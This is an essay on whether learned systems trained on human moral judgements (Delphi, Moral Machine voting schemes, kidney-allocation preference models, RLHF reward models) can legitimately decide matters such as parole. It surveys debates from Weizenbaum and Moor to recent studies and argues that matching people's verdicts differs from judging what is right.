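# Whether machines that learn moral judgements from people can have legitimate authority over life-changing decisions

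## What is being handed over, and to what kind of machine

Institutions make life-changing decisions about people, such as whether a person goes free, gets a job, enters a university, obtains credit or medical treatment, or keeps custody of a child. The decision subject is the person whose life the decision changes. Other people have nearly always made these decisions. Engineers can now train computer programs on records of what people decided, chose and approved of, and then give the programs new cases to judge. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a machine could ever rightly hold authority over such decisions.

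In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that hiring, credit and admissions decisions rarely rest with one person who decides as he or she sees fit. Organisations make them under formal rules, with several people in set roles, and often with some way for the person affected to learn the grounds, correct a mistake or challenge the outcome. Those protections exist because individual humans are hard to read and prone to bias. The chapter therefore rejects the picture of automation as replacing one black box, a human judge, with another. An institution that brings in a machine may lose some of these protections as well as handing over the verdict. For example, it may no longer hold the meeting at which an applicant could point out that the file describes somebody else.

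### Degrees of delegation

Institutions can hand over more or less of a decision, and the simplest test of how much is who has to act for the outcome to change. If the machine only advises, nothing happens until a person decides. A parole board, for example, might read a risk score alongside the prison's reports and the prisoner's letter, and give the score as much weight as it likes. If the machine's recommendation takes effect by default, somebody has to step in to stop a refusal or release. If the machine's decision is final, nobody in the process can overturn it.

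The formal arrangement can mislead about who made a decision. A board that approves whatever the machine's score suggests, without reading further, has in effect delegated the decision. People can also attribute their own decisions to a machine. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher Moor (1979) gave the example of a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. The managers had made the decision and could use the computer to deflect blame.

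### Fitting a program to examples

The machines at issue are learned systems, which are programs that get their rule for deciding from examples rather than from a person who wrote it out. Suppose a parole authority has ten thousand old case files. A clerk records facts from each one that a computer can store (age, offence, years served, disciplinary reports) and adds a label, the answer the program should learn to give, such as "granted" or "refused". Adjustable numbers in the program, called weights, set how much each fact or combination of facts counts. The program guesses an answer for every file, and the training procedure compares the guesses with the labels and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the total error. After many rounds the guesses mostly match the labels, and the engineers test the program on files they had kept back, to see whether it has picked up a pattern or only memorised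 the old cases. What the labels record is called the target. The choice of target matters more than almost anything else, because the same procedure will fit the weights to a later arrest, a board's verdict or a column that a clerk filled in by mistake.

### Three forms of automation

Barocas and colleagues distinguish three things that people can mean by automating a decision, and only two of them depend on learning.

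An agency may have programmers write software that applies its existing written rules, for instance on who qualifies for a benefit. People still set the rules, and the computer applies them the same way every time, which helps people whose cases would otherwise depend on an official's mood. But programmers make errors, and when a policy is vague they may fill the gaps themselves, making policy without the authority to do so. A fixed form also has no room for facts that nobody foresaw. In one assessment for state-provided home care, the assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Faulty software of this hand-written kind led to the convictions of hundreds of British postmasters for theft or fraud over some twenty years.

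Often, though, there is no written rule to code. Teachers grade essays without being able to say exactly how they do it. Earlier programmers tried to get experts to explain their reasoning so that it could be coded as explicit rules, but these "expert systems" disappointed, partly because people cannot always explain how they reason. Engineers can avoid this problem by imitating past decisions. They collect essays that teachers have already graded and fit a program to the grades. The program may be more consistent than the teachers, since it smooths out differences between graders. But it may also reach the same grades for different reasons. A program that rewards sophisticated vocabulary can match human graders fairly well, because good writers tend to have large vocabularies, but it doesn't check an essay's logic or facts. Barocas and colleagues conclude that such systems can be too similar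 to human decision makers and too different from them at the same time.

Predictive optimisation bases decisions on forecasts of a future outcome. A university that chooses students in the traditional way argues about how much achievement, character and hardship should each count. Under predictive optimisation, it picks a target, such as an applicant's later grade average, and uses data on past students to set the weights. The argument is then about the target rather than the criteria. This has some advantages, since the institution has to state what it wants to achieve and anyone with the data can measure how accurate the forecasts are.

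A decision can be arbitrary because officials apply a rule inconsistently or because the rule has no good reason behind it, a distinction Barocas and colleagues take from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A coach who picks the track team by the colour of the runners' shoes is arbitrary in the second way, however consistently he does it. Coding a rule and imitating past verdicts both help with inconsistency, but neither supplies a reason that the old rule or verdicts lacked. Predictive optimisation is an attempt to supply one, since it counts a fact only so far as the fact helps to predict the target, but that is a good reason only if the target was the right thing to care about.

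The line between imitating human judgement and predicting outcomes is not always clear. Whether a former prisoner is rearrested, for example, depends partly on police officers, who miss many crimes and choose whom to arrest for some of those they do see. Barocas and colleagues describe many attempts to predict a seemingly objective target as "replicating human judgment in disguise".

Imitation raises the moral question most directly, because the labels the machine learns from are themselves verdicts on people. A machine that reproduces them may look as though it has learned to judge. Predictive optimisation raises the question only when a forecast replaces a judgement of the person. This happens when a forecast is used to keep a particular prisoner in his cell, but not when a hospital forecasts how many beds it will need next week. Critics object that a forecast is the wrong kind of substitute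 for a judgement about a person.

### A parole board in three versions

Suppose a prisoner has served twelve years of a twenty-year sentence for a robbery in which a bystander was badly hurt. He has behaved well for the last eight years, and he applies for early release. A machine has replaced the parole board and will decide his application.

In one version, the machine forecasts reoffending by estimating the probability that a prisoner will be rearrested within three years. It gives this prisoner a probability of 18%. Somebody still has to decide what probability is low enough for release. That depends on how much risk the public should bear for the sake of a prisoner's liberty, which no amount of rearrest data can determine.

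Another version imitates the board. Its engineers fitted it to thousands of the board's verdicts, and its output amounts to a prediction that the board would have released him. Nobody needs to choose a threshold between risk and liberty, because the verdicts already reflect how the board weighs the two. They also reflect its other habits. If the board's members were harder on prisoners who had no family to go home to, the machine very likely will be too, though nobody will have stated that as a policy.

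The remaining version has to determine whether the prisoner deserves release, meaning whether the prisoner is owed it because of what he or she has done. Neither of the other outputs settles this, since a prisoner can deserve release and still be likely to offend again, or be harmless and not deserve it. Archives also don't record what people deserve, so the training labels would have to be somebody's opinions. As far as its training goes, this machine would therefore be another imitator, fitted to people's answers to a harder question.

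Moor's distinction between decisions made under clear standards and those made under fuzzy ones helps show why the three machines need different tests. Under clear standards, results can be sorted into correct and incorrect. A horse either wins or loses, so if a bettor keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how. Under fuzzy standards, such sorting is difficult. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but one can ask the professor to justify a particular grade and see whether the justification holds up. The forecasting machine's forecasts fall mostly under clear standards, while the desert machine's decisions fall under fuzzy ones. The imitator is easy to misjudge because its percentage of agreement with the board looks like a clear record, although the board reached its own verdicts under fuzzy standards. Even a high score leaves open whether the board was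 right.

### How the dispute began

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that mimicked some of a therapist's conversation. He was disturbed by how readily people credited it with understanding. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he discussed the question of what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer, and said it was obscene even to ask. He accepted that computers might reach correct decisions in some such cases, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to ...", in a passage that Moor quotes. In *Judging Computation*, Berry (2024) quotes Weizenbaum's conclusion that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The first passage rules computers out permanently, whereas the word "now" in the second leaves open the possibility of giving them such tasks if somebody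 ever built a wise one.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he could set no bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He argued that a computer's upbringing, and so its experience of the world, must differ from a human being's, and that its intelligence will therefore always be alien to a certain range of human affairs. He separately objected that machine psychotherapy would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, much as some surgeons, after years of cutting and sewing, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. Better software would not obviously meet this second objection, because it concerns what the practice does to people's idea of a human being.

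John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field, had written the hostile draft review that Weizenbaum was answering, and he answered back within days. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, denied that different experience prevents understanding, and offered as a counter-example people who can neither see, hear nor speak and who nonetheless come to view the world much as others do. This seems weak. Such people have human bodies and grow up in human families, and a computer has neither. McCarthy was on firmer ground when he asked whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment if its makers take medicine's customary precautions in testing for efficacy and side-effects. If the trouble with a machine is that it might harm people, then one can look and see whether it does. (A clinical trial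 might still miss the slow cultural harm that Weizenbaum had in mind.)

The two men agreed more about the facts than their tone suggests. McCarthy called work on a computer psychotherapist premature. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) still placed no limit on how well a program might eventually understand people and did not think the problem was ready to be worked on.

Buchanan (1976), another Stanford computer scientist, who had worked on the medical program MYCIN, gave a calmer reading in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. In his summary, Weizenbaum argues that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe. Weizenbaum concludes that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding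 and empathy. Buchanan doubted that the moral premise was as simple as it looked, because it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. A prisoner might also prefer anonymity if he expects a parole board to dislike his appearance.

Moor joined the dispute three years later and thought both camps were too sure of themselves. He held that how well a computer can make decisions is an empirical question, and that in 1979 nobody knew the answer for most kinds of decision. Against Weizenbaum, he argued that an outsider may lack information but still be competent. A visiting physician, for example, can understand a community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there. He also noted that "bases" is ambiguous. It could mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it offers, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must be unacceptable. A computer might conceivably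 support its rulings with detailed precedents and an excellent theory of justice.

Moor cited MYCIN as evidence that computers could give justifications. MYCIN advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections and could explain how it arrived at its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. But MYCIN ran on more than two hundred explicit rules drawn from experts' criteria, so its explanations could cite the rules that had produced the advice. A system fitted to examples has no such list of rules, so it is harder to get justifications from it, which Moor considered the best kind of evidence for competence when standards are fuzzy.

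Moor rejected some plausible limits on what computers should decide. One was that they should never make a decision that humans cannot override. If computers drove cars far more safely than people do, and accidents soared whenever people intervened, there would be a good case for removing the override. He did accept that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or their order of priority, because we have nothing further by which to check such a choice. The ethicist Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can maintain this limit, since values are intertwined with the decisions that computers make. The parole machines partly support Johnson's view. People can keep control of the forecaster's threshold, but the imitator has learned the board's unwritten ranking of safety against liberty along with everything else.

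### Whether it can judge and whether it may decide

Moor separated the ability to make decisions from the power to make them in answering a different objection, that only the humans who use computers really decide anything. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election under the Constitution.

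The same is true of parole. A retired judge may be wiser than anyone on the parole board, but only the board can release a prisoner. So there are two questions to ask about the machine. The first is whether it can judge at all, as opposed to predicting what judges would say, and if so how well. The second is whether it may decide, which is a question about legitimacy, the moral permissibility of holding that power over others. Judging well would not be enough to give it legitimacy. Moor thought that consequences should settle who decides, and that we should delegate decisions wherever a computer would better serve our goals and values. His own example fits poorly with this view, because a president holds office by winning the election, and would still hold it if the losing candidate were the better judge.

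## How a machine learns moral judgements from people

Whether a machine can judge at all depends first on what it learns in training. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) proposed a method that much later work resembles. Researchers describe moral dilemmas as lists of features, ask people which action is right in each, and fit a program to the answers. For a donated kidney, the features might include how urgently a patient needs it and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. Choosing the features already takes moral judgement. Conitzer and colleagues asked, for example, whether it should count that a patient has given a lot of money to medical research.

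People's answers to moral dilemmas shift with the wording and order of the questions. A program meant to predict those answers should reproduce the shifts, but one meant to judge coherently should probably avoid them. Training that rewards only agreement with people's answers favours prediction.

A machine can learn moral judgements from people paid to write verdicts, people who choose between two cases, official files, or the feedback and written principles that developers use to train language models.

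### Verdicts written for pay

The best-known system trained on verdicts is Delphi, which researchers in Seattle put online in 2021. A user typed in an action and got back a short judgement, such as "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that the public had sent Delphi more than four million queries. The fullest account of the system is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

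Delphi's training material, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. The team built it by merging four existing datasets, whose judgements came mainly from educated white Americans doing paid piecework online. Each entry pairs a situation with a class (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase. Software then generated more entries from the existing ones. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the opposite statement, that doing so is rude, and labelled that as one to disagree with. People must therefore have written well under 1.7 million of the judgements.

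The team started with a Google language model that had 11 billion adjustable weights and had already learned from a great deal of text. They used a version with further training on common-sense questions. A system can't tell whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin unless it has learned something about electricity. The team then trained the model on the Norm Bank in four passes, which took about 72 hours. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only a thousandth of the examples, which suggests that much of what Delphi needed was already in the language model.

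Delphi's answers matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen. The team measured this by having three paid workers judge whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, then taking the majority view. GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, scored 79.5% without any examples to guide it. Delphi also took added details into account. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

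It wrongly called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find this unclean and offensive. It also got strange questions wrong that almost anyone would get right, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* gives a milder example, in which "becoming a robot" was bad but "becoming a cyborg" was acceptable.

Jiang and colleagues measured Delphi's bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of cases overall, and in about 6% of cases where people were described by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate of denial fell to 0.2%. They took this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's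 aspirations as well as their prejudices. The result also shows how easily a statement about what is can be mistaken for one about what ought to be. Critics have charged that Delphi as a whole confuses description with judgement.

The team tried two fixes. They asked workers to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public demo, many of them about race or gender, and retrained it on the corrections. This roughly halved the rate at which Delphi denied rights. They also built a hybrid in which hand-written principles, such as "do not kill", could override the learned verdicts. It did 3.7% better on morally loaded trick questions and 2% worse on ordinary ones. They modelled this on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 suggested finding moral principles by looking for patterns in competent people's judgements. He later held that principles must also be able to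 correct those judgements.

Delphi is now mainly of historical interest. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say that people increasingly deploy general-purpose language models as moral advisers. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to anyone's decisions.

### Choices between pairs

A verdict on a single act doesn't show how much each fact about it counted. Researchers who want to know this often present two cases and ask which should have priority. Write x_A for the list of facts about patient A, x_B for the same facts about patient B, and w for a list of weights, one per fact. The usual model of the choice is then

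P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(x_A − x_B)))

The score gap, w·(x_A − x_B), is the difference between the patients on each fact, multiplied by that fact's weight and added up across all the facts. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a large gap in A's favour pushes the probability towards 1. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make a person's recorded choices most probable. Statisticians call this model the Bradley–Terry model. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to kidney patients, with daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis as one of eight facts.

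Suppose the fitted weights are 0.05 for each year younger and −0.4 for each daily drink (invented numbers). Patient A is 30 and takes three drinks a day, and patient B is 50 and takes none. Relative to B, A gains 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 for youth and loses 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 for drinking, so the score gap is −0.2. The formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.2)), or about 0.45, that this person would choose A. The model therefore predicts that the person is close to undecided, with a slight preference for B.

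Now suppose that the person behind those weights ignores drinking below four drinks a day but counts four or more heavily. Neither patient drinks that much, so only age matters, and the person would choose A every time. The model has a single weight for drinks, so it has to spread the penalty for heavy drinking evenly over every drink, including the first three. It wrongly predicts that the person would hesitate, and a machine that acted on the higher score would give the kidney to B. More answers from the same person wouldn't fix this, because a straight-line model cannot represent a threshold. An engineer could add a further fact, "four or more drinks", but would have to know about the threshold first.

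In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for who gets a kidney. The participants said which facts should count and then talked through three pairs of patients. Ten of them used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a straight line. One counted whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Some gave a fact more or less weight depending on other facts about the patient. For instance, two thought that dependants matter only when they are young.

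In the interviews, participants also gave reasons that a weight does not record. Some counted past drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for it. Both groups would produce a negative weight on drinks, and the weight would not show whether it reflected a medical forecast or blame. The difference would matter a good deal to a patient who had been sober for five years.

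Four participants changed their minds about a fact while explaining it, and six were unsure of their decisions. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision", one said after choosing. Many thought that adding up weights came closest to what they were doing, but they could say only which facts counted for more, not by how much. Thirteen saw a use for AI in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted cautious use with a good deal of human oversight. Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of this is in the population, but they do show that the straight-line model misdescribes how some thoughtful people decide.

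### The same question on another day

Most surveys of this kind ask each person each question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the order to make the repeats hard to spot. They analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another. On pairs where nearly everybody agreed, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time, but on controversial pairs they departed from it 10–18% of the time. Only five of the 52 answered every repeated pair the same way each time. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result for trolley problems and other dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8–20% of participants reversed their judgement.

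Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation. In the larger study, people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice. They also changed their answers most on pairs where their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as one would expect if these were close calls.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Part of the disagreement arises because each model learned from only 60 answers. When the researchers generated the answers with a fixed rule, the models still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

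A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found changes of 6–20%, with more changes on pairs that involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to these people did worse for those whose answers were less stable. When models were trained on one person at a time, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable.

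Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a machine should learn from their early answers, or working out what they really thought, in which case it should learn from the late ones. Keswani and colleagues say a record of choices can't show which, because it doesn't include anyone's reasons for changing. The participants were laypeople deciding hypothetical cases over a couple of weeks. Transplant doctors might be more consistent, and anybody might change more over ten years.

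These figures limit how accurately a program can predict a person's moral judgements. If people give their usual answer on controversial pairs 82–90% of the time, a program that always predicted that answer would be right equally often, and no program could reliably do better by learning the person's preferences. A much higher overall score means that most of the test cases were easy. Delphi scored 92.8% on a collection that its makers describe as largely simple and familiar scenarios. Parole boards and transplant committees see more hard cases.

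### Official records

The files of an examination office or a parole board are attractive training material because they record decisions by officials that had consequences for real people. These decisions are harder to probe than survey answers, because a board would notice if someone gave it the same case twice.

An essay grader that rewards a large vocabulary can closely match human judgements for the wrong reasons. Suppose teachers passed 50 of 100 old essays because of their arguments. Rare words are common in 45 of the essays that passed, but in only five of those that failed. A program that looked only at rare words would agree with the teachers on 90 of the 100 essays. Testing it on essays that the engineers had kept back would not reveal the problem, because rare words and good arguments go together in those essays too.

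The program has found a cue, a fact that tends to accompany the reason for a mark but isn't itself a reason. It fails students who argue well in plain words and passes those who string rare words together into nonsense. Once students hear about this, more of them will write such nonsense, and the 90% will no longer describe how the program performs. As *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out, people may also examine such a program's marks less critically because the marks look objective.

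Parole decisions raise the same problem, because a board knows things that aren't in the files. A board might tend to release prisoners who can describe a believable plan for life outside. The file leaves out the plan but records how many visitors the prisoner had. If prisoners with plans usually have visitors too, the training procedure will give visits a large weight. A prisoner whose family lives too far away to visit will then get a lower score, even though the board never held a lack of visitors against anyone.

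### Feedback and written principles

Language models first learn by predicting text, much of which contains moral opinions. Developers then adjust their behaviour using people's feedback, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Hidden Consensus* (2026) outlines the standard procedure, in which developers collect people's comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to the pooled judgements, and train the language model to score well by it. A labeller might read two answers to a question about assisted dying and pick the better one. The reward model is a second program that gives every answer a single number. Developers commonly fit it with the same formula as for the kidney patients, except that a large network works out the scores and nobody draws up a list of facts and weights. A network can represent thresholds, so it avoids the mistake about the three drinks,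 but nobody can tell from reading its weights which considerations it has learned to use.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that a labeller's choice can extend the developer's own judgement, supply evidence of something, or carry authority of its own, and finds all three ideas in existing practice. The difference matters when people disagree. A labeller who departs from the instructions has made a mistake if labellers merely extend the developer's judgement, but if they have authority over how the system behaves, it is hard to see who is entitled to correct them. Some labels may also not express anything stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses labellers' inconsistency to check whether their choices reflect real preferences, and reports that inconsistency varies by subject.

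Developers also train models on written principles, such as the document Anthropic calls its constitution. In one form of the method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and a model also replaces the human labeller in judging which of two answers follows them better. People's moral judgements still influence the result, because people choose the principles and the model has learned from people's writing what words such as "harmful" and "fair" usually cover. The principles leave much to these learned meanings. For example, an instruction to avoid harm doesn't specify whether passing over a heavy drinker for a kidney counts as harming him.

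### Combining many people's judgements

A machine that acts for a whole society needs a way to turn many people's answers into one decision. One ambitious attempt used the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them whom it should kill. The full collection contains roughly forty million decisions from users in over two hundred countries, according to *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019). The website's founders wanted to find out how people decide such cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) realised, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, that the answers could also be used to automate the decisions.

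They used 18.25 million choices made by 1.3 million people. They described each outcome by 23 features, among them whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were pregnant women, male athletes or dogs. For each voter they fitted a list of weights, using a formula similar to the one above but based on the normal curve. They then averaged all the lists into one. In an emergency, the car would score the available outcomes with the average weights and pick the one with the highest score. The scheme is supposed to end with a vote, but the car can skip it because they proved that, under their model, a very wide class of voting rules, including most of the familiar ones, would accept that outcome.

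Although the dataset is large, the average visitor answered only 14 questions, too few to estimate that person's 23 weights reliably. In the team's simulations, which used only ten features, the method picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. The method has to rely on averaging to cancel the errors in each person's weights. The team also could not check the system's choices against what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together, because nobody knows what they would have chosen. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises the more basic question of how anyone could tell from such data whether a choice was moral.

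Averaging also disadvantages minorities, and more so as their disagreement with the majority grows. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a population of two groups, each united in its views, and examines how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree. Suppose 70% of people care only about giving the kidney to the younger patient and 30% care only about giving it to the one who drinks less. If the cases vary evenly, averaging the weights lets the 30% prevail in about 26% of disputes. If the minority instead puts most of its weight on favouring older patients, and so opposes the majority more directly, its share can fall to about 13%.

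That is still better than a majority vote on each case, in which a united minority of 30% would lose every dispute. But the advantage disappears if people report their views strategically. A group can exaggerate its views to pull the average towards them, and a larger group has more influence on the average. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever this strategic reporting reaches a stable outcome, the majority wins all the disputed cases.

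One alternative is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. This gives each group its proportionate share and gives nobody a reason to lie, but a patient denied a kidney because of a randomly chosen person's values would have a fair complaint. A further recommendation is to have people deliberate together before their preferences are aggregated, though far fewer people could take part in that than in the Moral Machine.

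In RLHF, developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model to them, without choosing a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average position. Suppose three labellers rank three answers in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets six points and B gets seven, so B wins even though three of the five labellers prefer A. The rule favours answers that few people mind, and it can average out a rare but important preference.

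However, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that pooled training does respect majorities if only one person labels each comparison. So the effective voting rule can depend on how a company organises its labelling work, though few people would see that as choosing a voting rule.

Pooling can also give a labeller who finds one answer deeply wrong less influence than her conviction warrants. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the fitted model multiplies each person's preferences by a factor that shrinks as the person becomes more decided. For a single comparison, the factor is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks a given answer. The factor is 0.25 for somebody equally likely to pick either answer, and less than 0.05 for somebody who picks the same answer 95% of the time.

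In the original proposal, Conitzer and colleagues addressed the worry that a machine taught by people could never be morally better than people. They replied that combining many people's views might cancel out individuals' odd mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes that each person makes independently. But averaging cannot distinguish one labeller's mistake from a minority's considered conviction, so it dilutes both. It also preserves any prejudice that most labellers share, because that prejudice is part of the average.

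## Predicting a verdict and judging what is right

Calling a widely shared view a prejudice implies that the people who share it can be wrong. A machine that only predicts what people would say cannot be wrong in this way, because its answer counts as correct whenever it matches theirs.

### Four questions about one case

Suppose Anna discovers that her brother has added $200 of invented costs to his travel expenses, and she is wondering whether to report him to his employer. We can predict whether she will report him, then wait to see if we were right. We can also predict the verdict most people would give on whether she should, and check that prediction with a survey. But neither waiting nor a survey would settle whether she should report him. That takes a moral judgement based on reasons, which might include how the fraud harms other people, what she owes her brother, and whether she could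 persuade him to pay the money back.

What people say also differs from what they do and from what they would stand by. Someone might say that Anna should report her brother, but keep quiet about his own brother. Someone else might give the same answer straight away, then change her mind on learning that the employer prosecutes people over small sums. So one can also ask whether people would give the same verdict after learning the facts and thinking about them.

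| Question | Kind of answer | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Will Anna report him? | Forecast of what will happen | She does the opposite |
| Would most people say she should? | Forecast of a verdict | A survey finds that they wouldn't |
| Would they still say so if they knew the facts and had thought it over? | Forecast of a considered verdict | People given the facts and time to think say something else |
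| Should she report him? | Moral judgement | Stronger reasons on the other side |

Predicting a verdict is easy to confuse with judging what is right because the answers can be the same. For example, a parole board and a machine that imitates it may both write "release".

### Asking language models what is right and what people do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about cases in which somebody witnesses a fraud, a burglary or an assault. The researchers varied the seriousness of the crime over four levels (the frauds ran from $20 of padded expenses to $20,000) and the witness's closeness to the culprit over another four, from stranger to family member. They wrote 27 versions of each of the 16 combinations and asked, for each version, whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it,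 and whether "you" report it. That made 1,296 prompts, each asking for a yes or no and a reason.

On average, the models chose reporting more than 90% of the time, both when asked what was right and when asked what they would do themselves. They predicted that people would report only about half the time. Their predictions about people also depended much more on who the culprit was than their other answers did. In one case, a witness's best friend was clearing valuables out of a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report him because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. It also answered that loyalty keeps people from reporting in such cases.

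The paper treats this gap as an inconsistency and warns that advice from such models may seem detached from how people reason and act. This seems mistaken, or at least hasty, because it is consistent to think that people ought to report a burglar and that they often won't. A good adviser needs to be able to distinguish the two.

But the results don't show that the models were judging, either. People write about what they do and about what they ought to do. A model that had only learned to predict both kinds of writing would give the same pattern of answers. It would answer "is it right to report?" by predicting what respectable people would say. Distinguishing judgement from prediction would require cases in which respectable opinion is wrong, but the study used cases with fairly clear expectations about what a witness should do.

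The researchers' own check involved the same confusion. They tested the predictions of what people do against the answers of four annotators, who had said whether each of 80 cases should be reported. Those answers are evidence of what the annotators approved of, but the annotators may well have behaved differently if the culprit had been their own brother.

The paper also suggests that the models may favour some cultures' views by giving loyalty so little weight, since some traditions treat duties to one's family as moral duties. If loyalty really is a reason for Anna to keep quiet, and not only a temptation, the models may recommend reporting too often. Counting the people who keep quiet would not settle whether loyalty is a reason or a temptation.

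### Why matching people's verdicts is not enough

The argument for keeping prediction and judgement apart is short:

1. A system that imitates human verdicts succeeds when its outputs match those verdicts.
2. A moral judgement succeeds when it fits the reasons that bear on the case.
3. People's verdicts sometimes fail to fit the reasons.
4. So a system can succeed completely at matching people's verdicts and still give the wrong moral answer.

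The difference between predicting a verdict and judging what is right is clearest in an unjust society. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) points out that hostility to Roma people is common in much of Europe, and that in some areas most of the population shares it. In a hypothetical town, 95% of residents think a landlord may turn away a family for being Roma, and engineers train a program on thousands of the residents' verdicts on housing disputes. A program that always sides with the landlord in such cases will match 95% of the verdicts, while one that always sides with the family will match 5%, so training will push the program towards the landlord's side. More verdicts from the town, or a larger model, would only bring the program closer to the town's view.

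Suppose one resident, who already knows what her neighbours think, objects that being Roma is no reason to refuse somebody a home. The engineers' accuracy score can register her objection only as an error. Talat and colleagues give two historical examples of the same problem, the defence of slavery in the nineteenth century and homophobia in the twentieth. In both cases, a machine that had learned the common verdict perfectly would have learned an injustice.

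One could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the third premise and holding that right and wrong are whatever a society agrees on. That would imply that people who campaigned against slavery while most people supported it were mistaken until they won a majority, which few people who think about it are willing to accept.

A better response is to accept the argument and ask how much it proves. People are usually right that one shouldn't steal from a friend, so agreeing with them on such matters is decent evidence of being right. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the judgements are about groups those people look down on. The argument is also about how success is measured, not what happens inside the system. A student marked only on whether she agrees with her teacher might still come to understand the subject. Similarly, a program trained to match verdicts might pick up the considerations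 behind them, which would be a step towards moral competence, but its agreement score can't show whether it has done so.

### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi became the main target of this argument. Talat and colleagues first made their case in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), and Jiang and colleagues answered that version in the later edition of their own paper.

Delphi's makers presented it as a work of descriptive ethics, which records what people believe about right and wrong without judging whether they are correct. Talat and colleagues replied that the answer "it's rude" is a verdict on how someone ought to behave, not a description of anybody's beliefs, whatever Delphi's makers intended. They also noticed that some of its verdicts had little to do with morality. For example, Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy, which is sound health advice, but ignoring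 it wrongs nobody.

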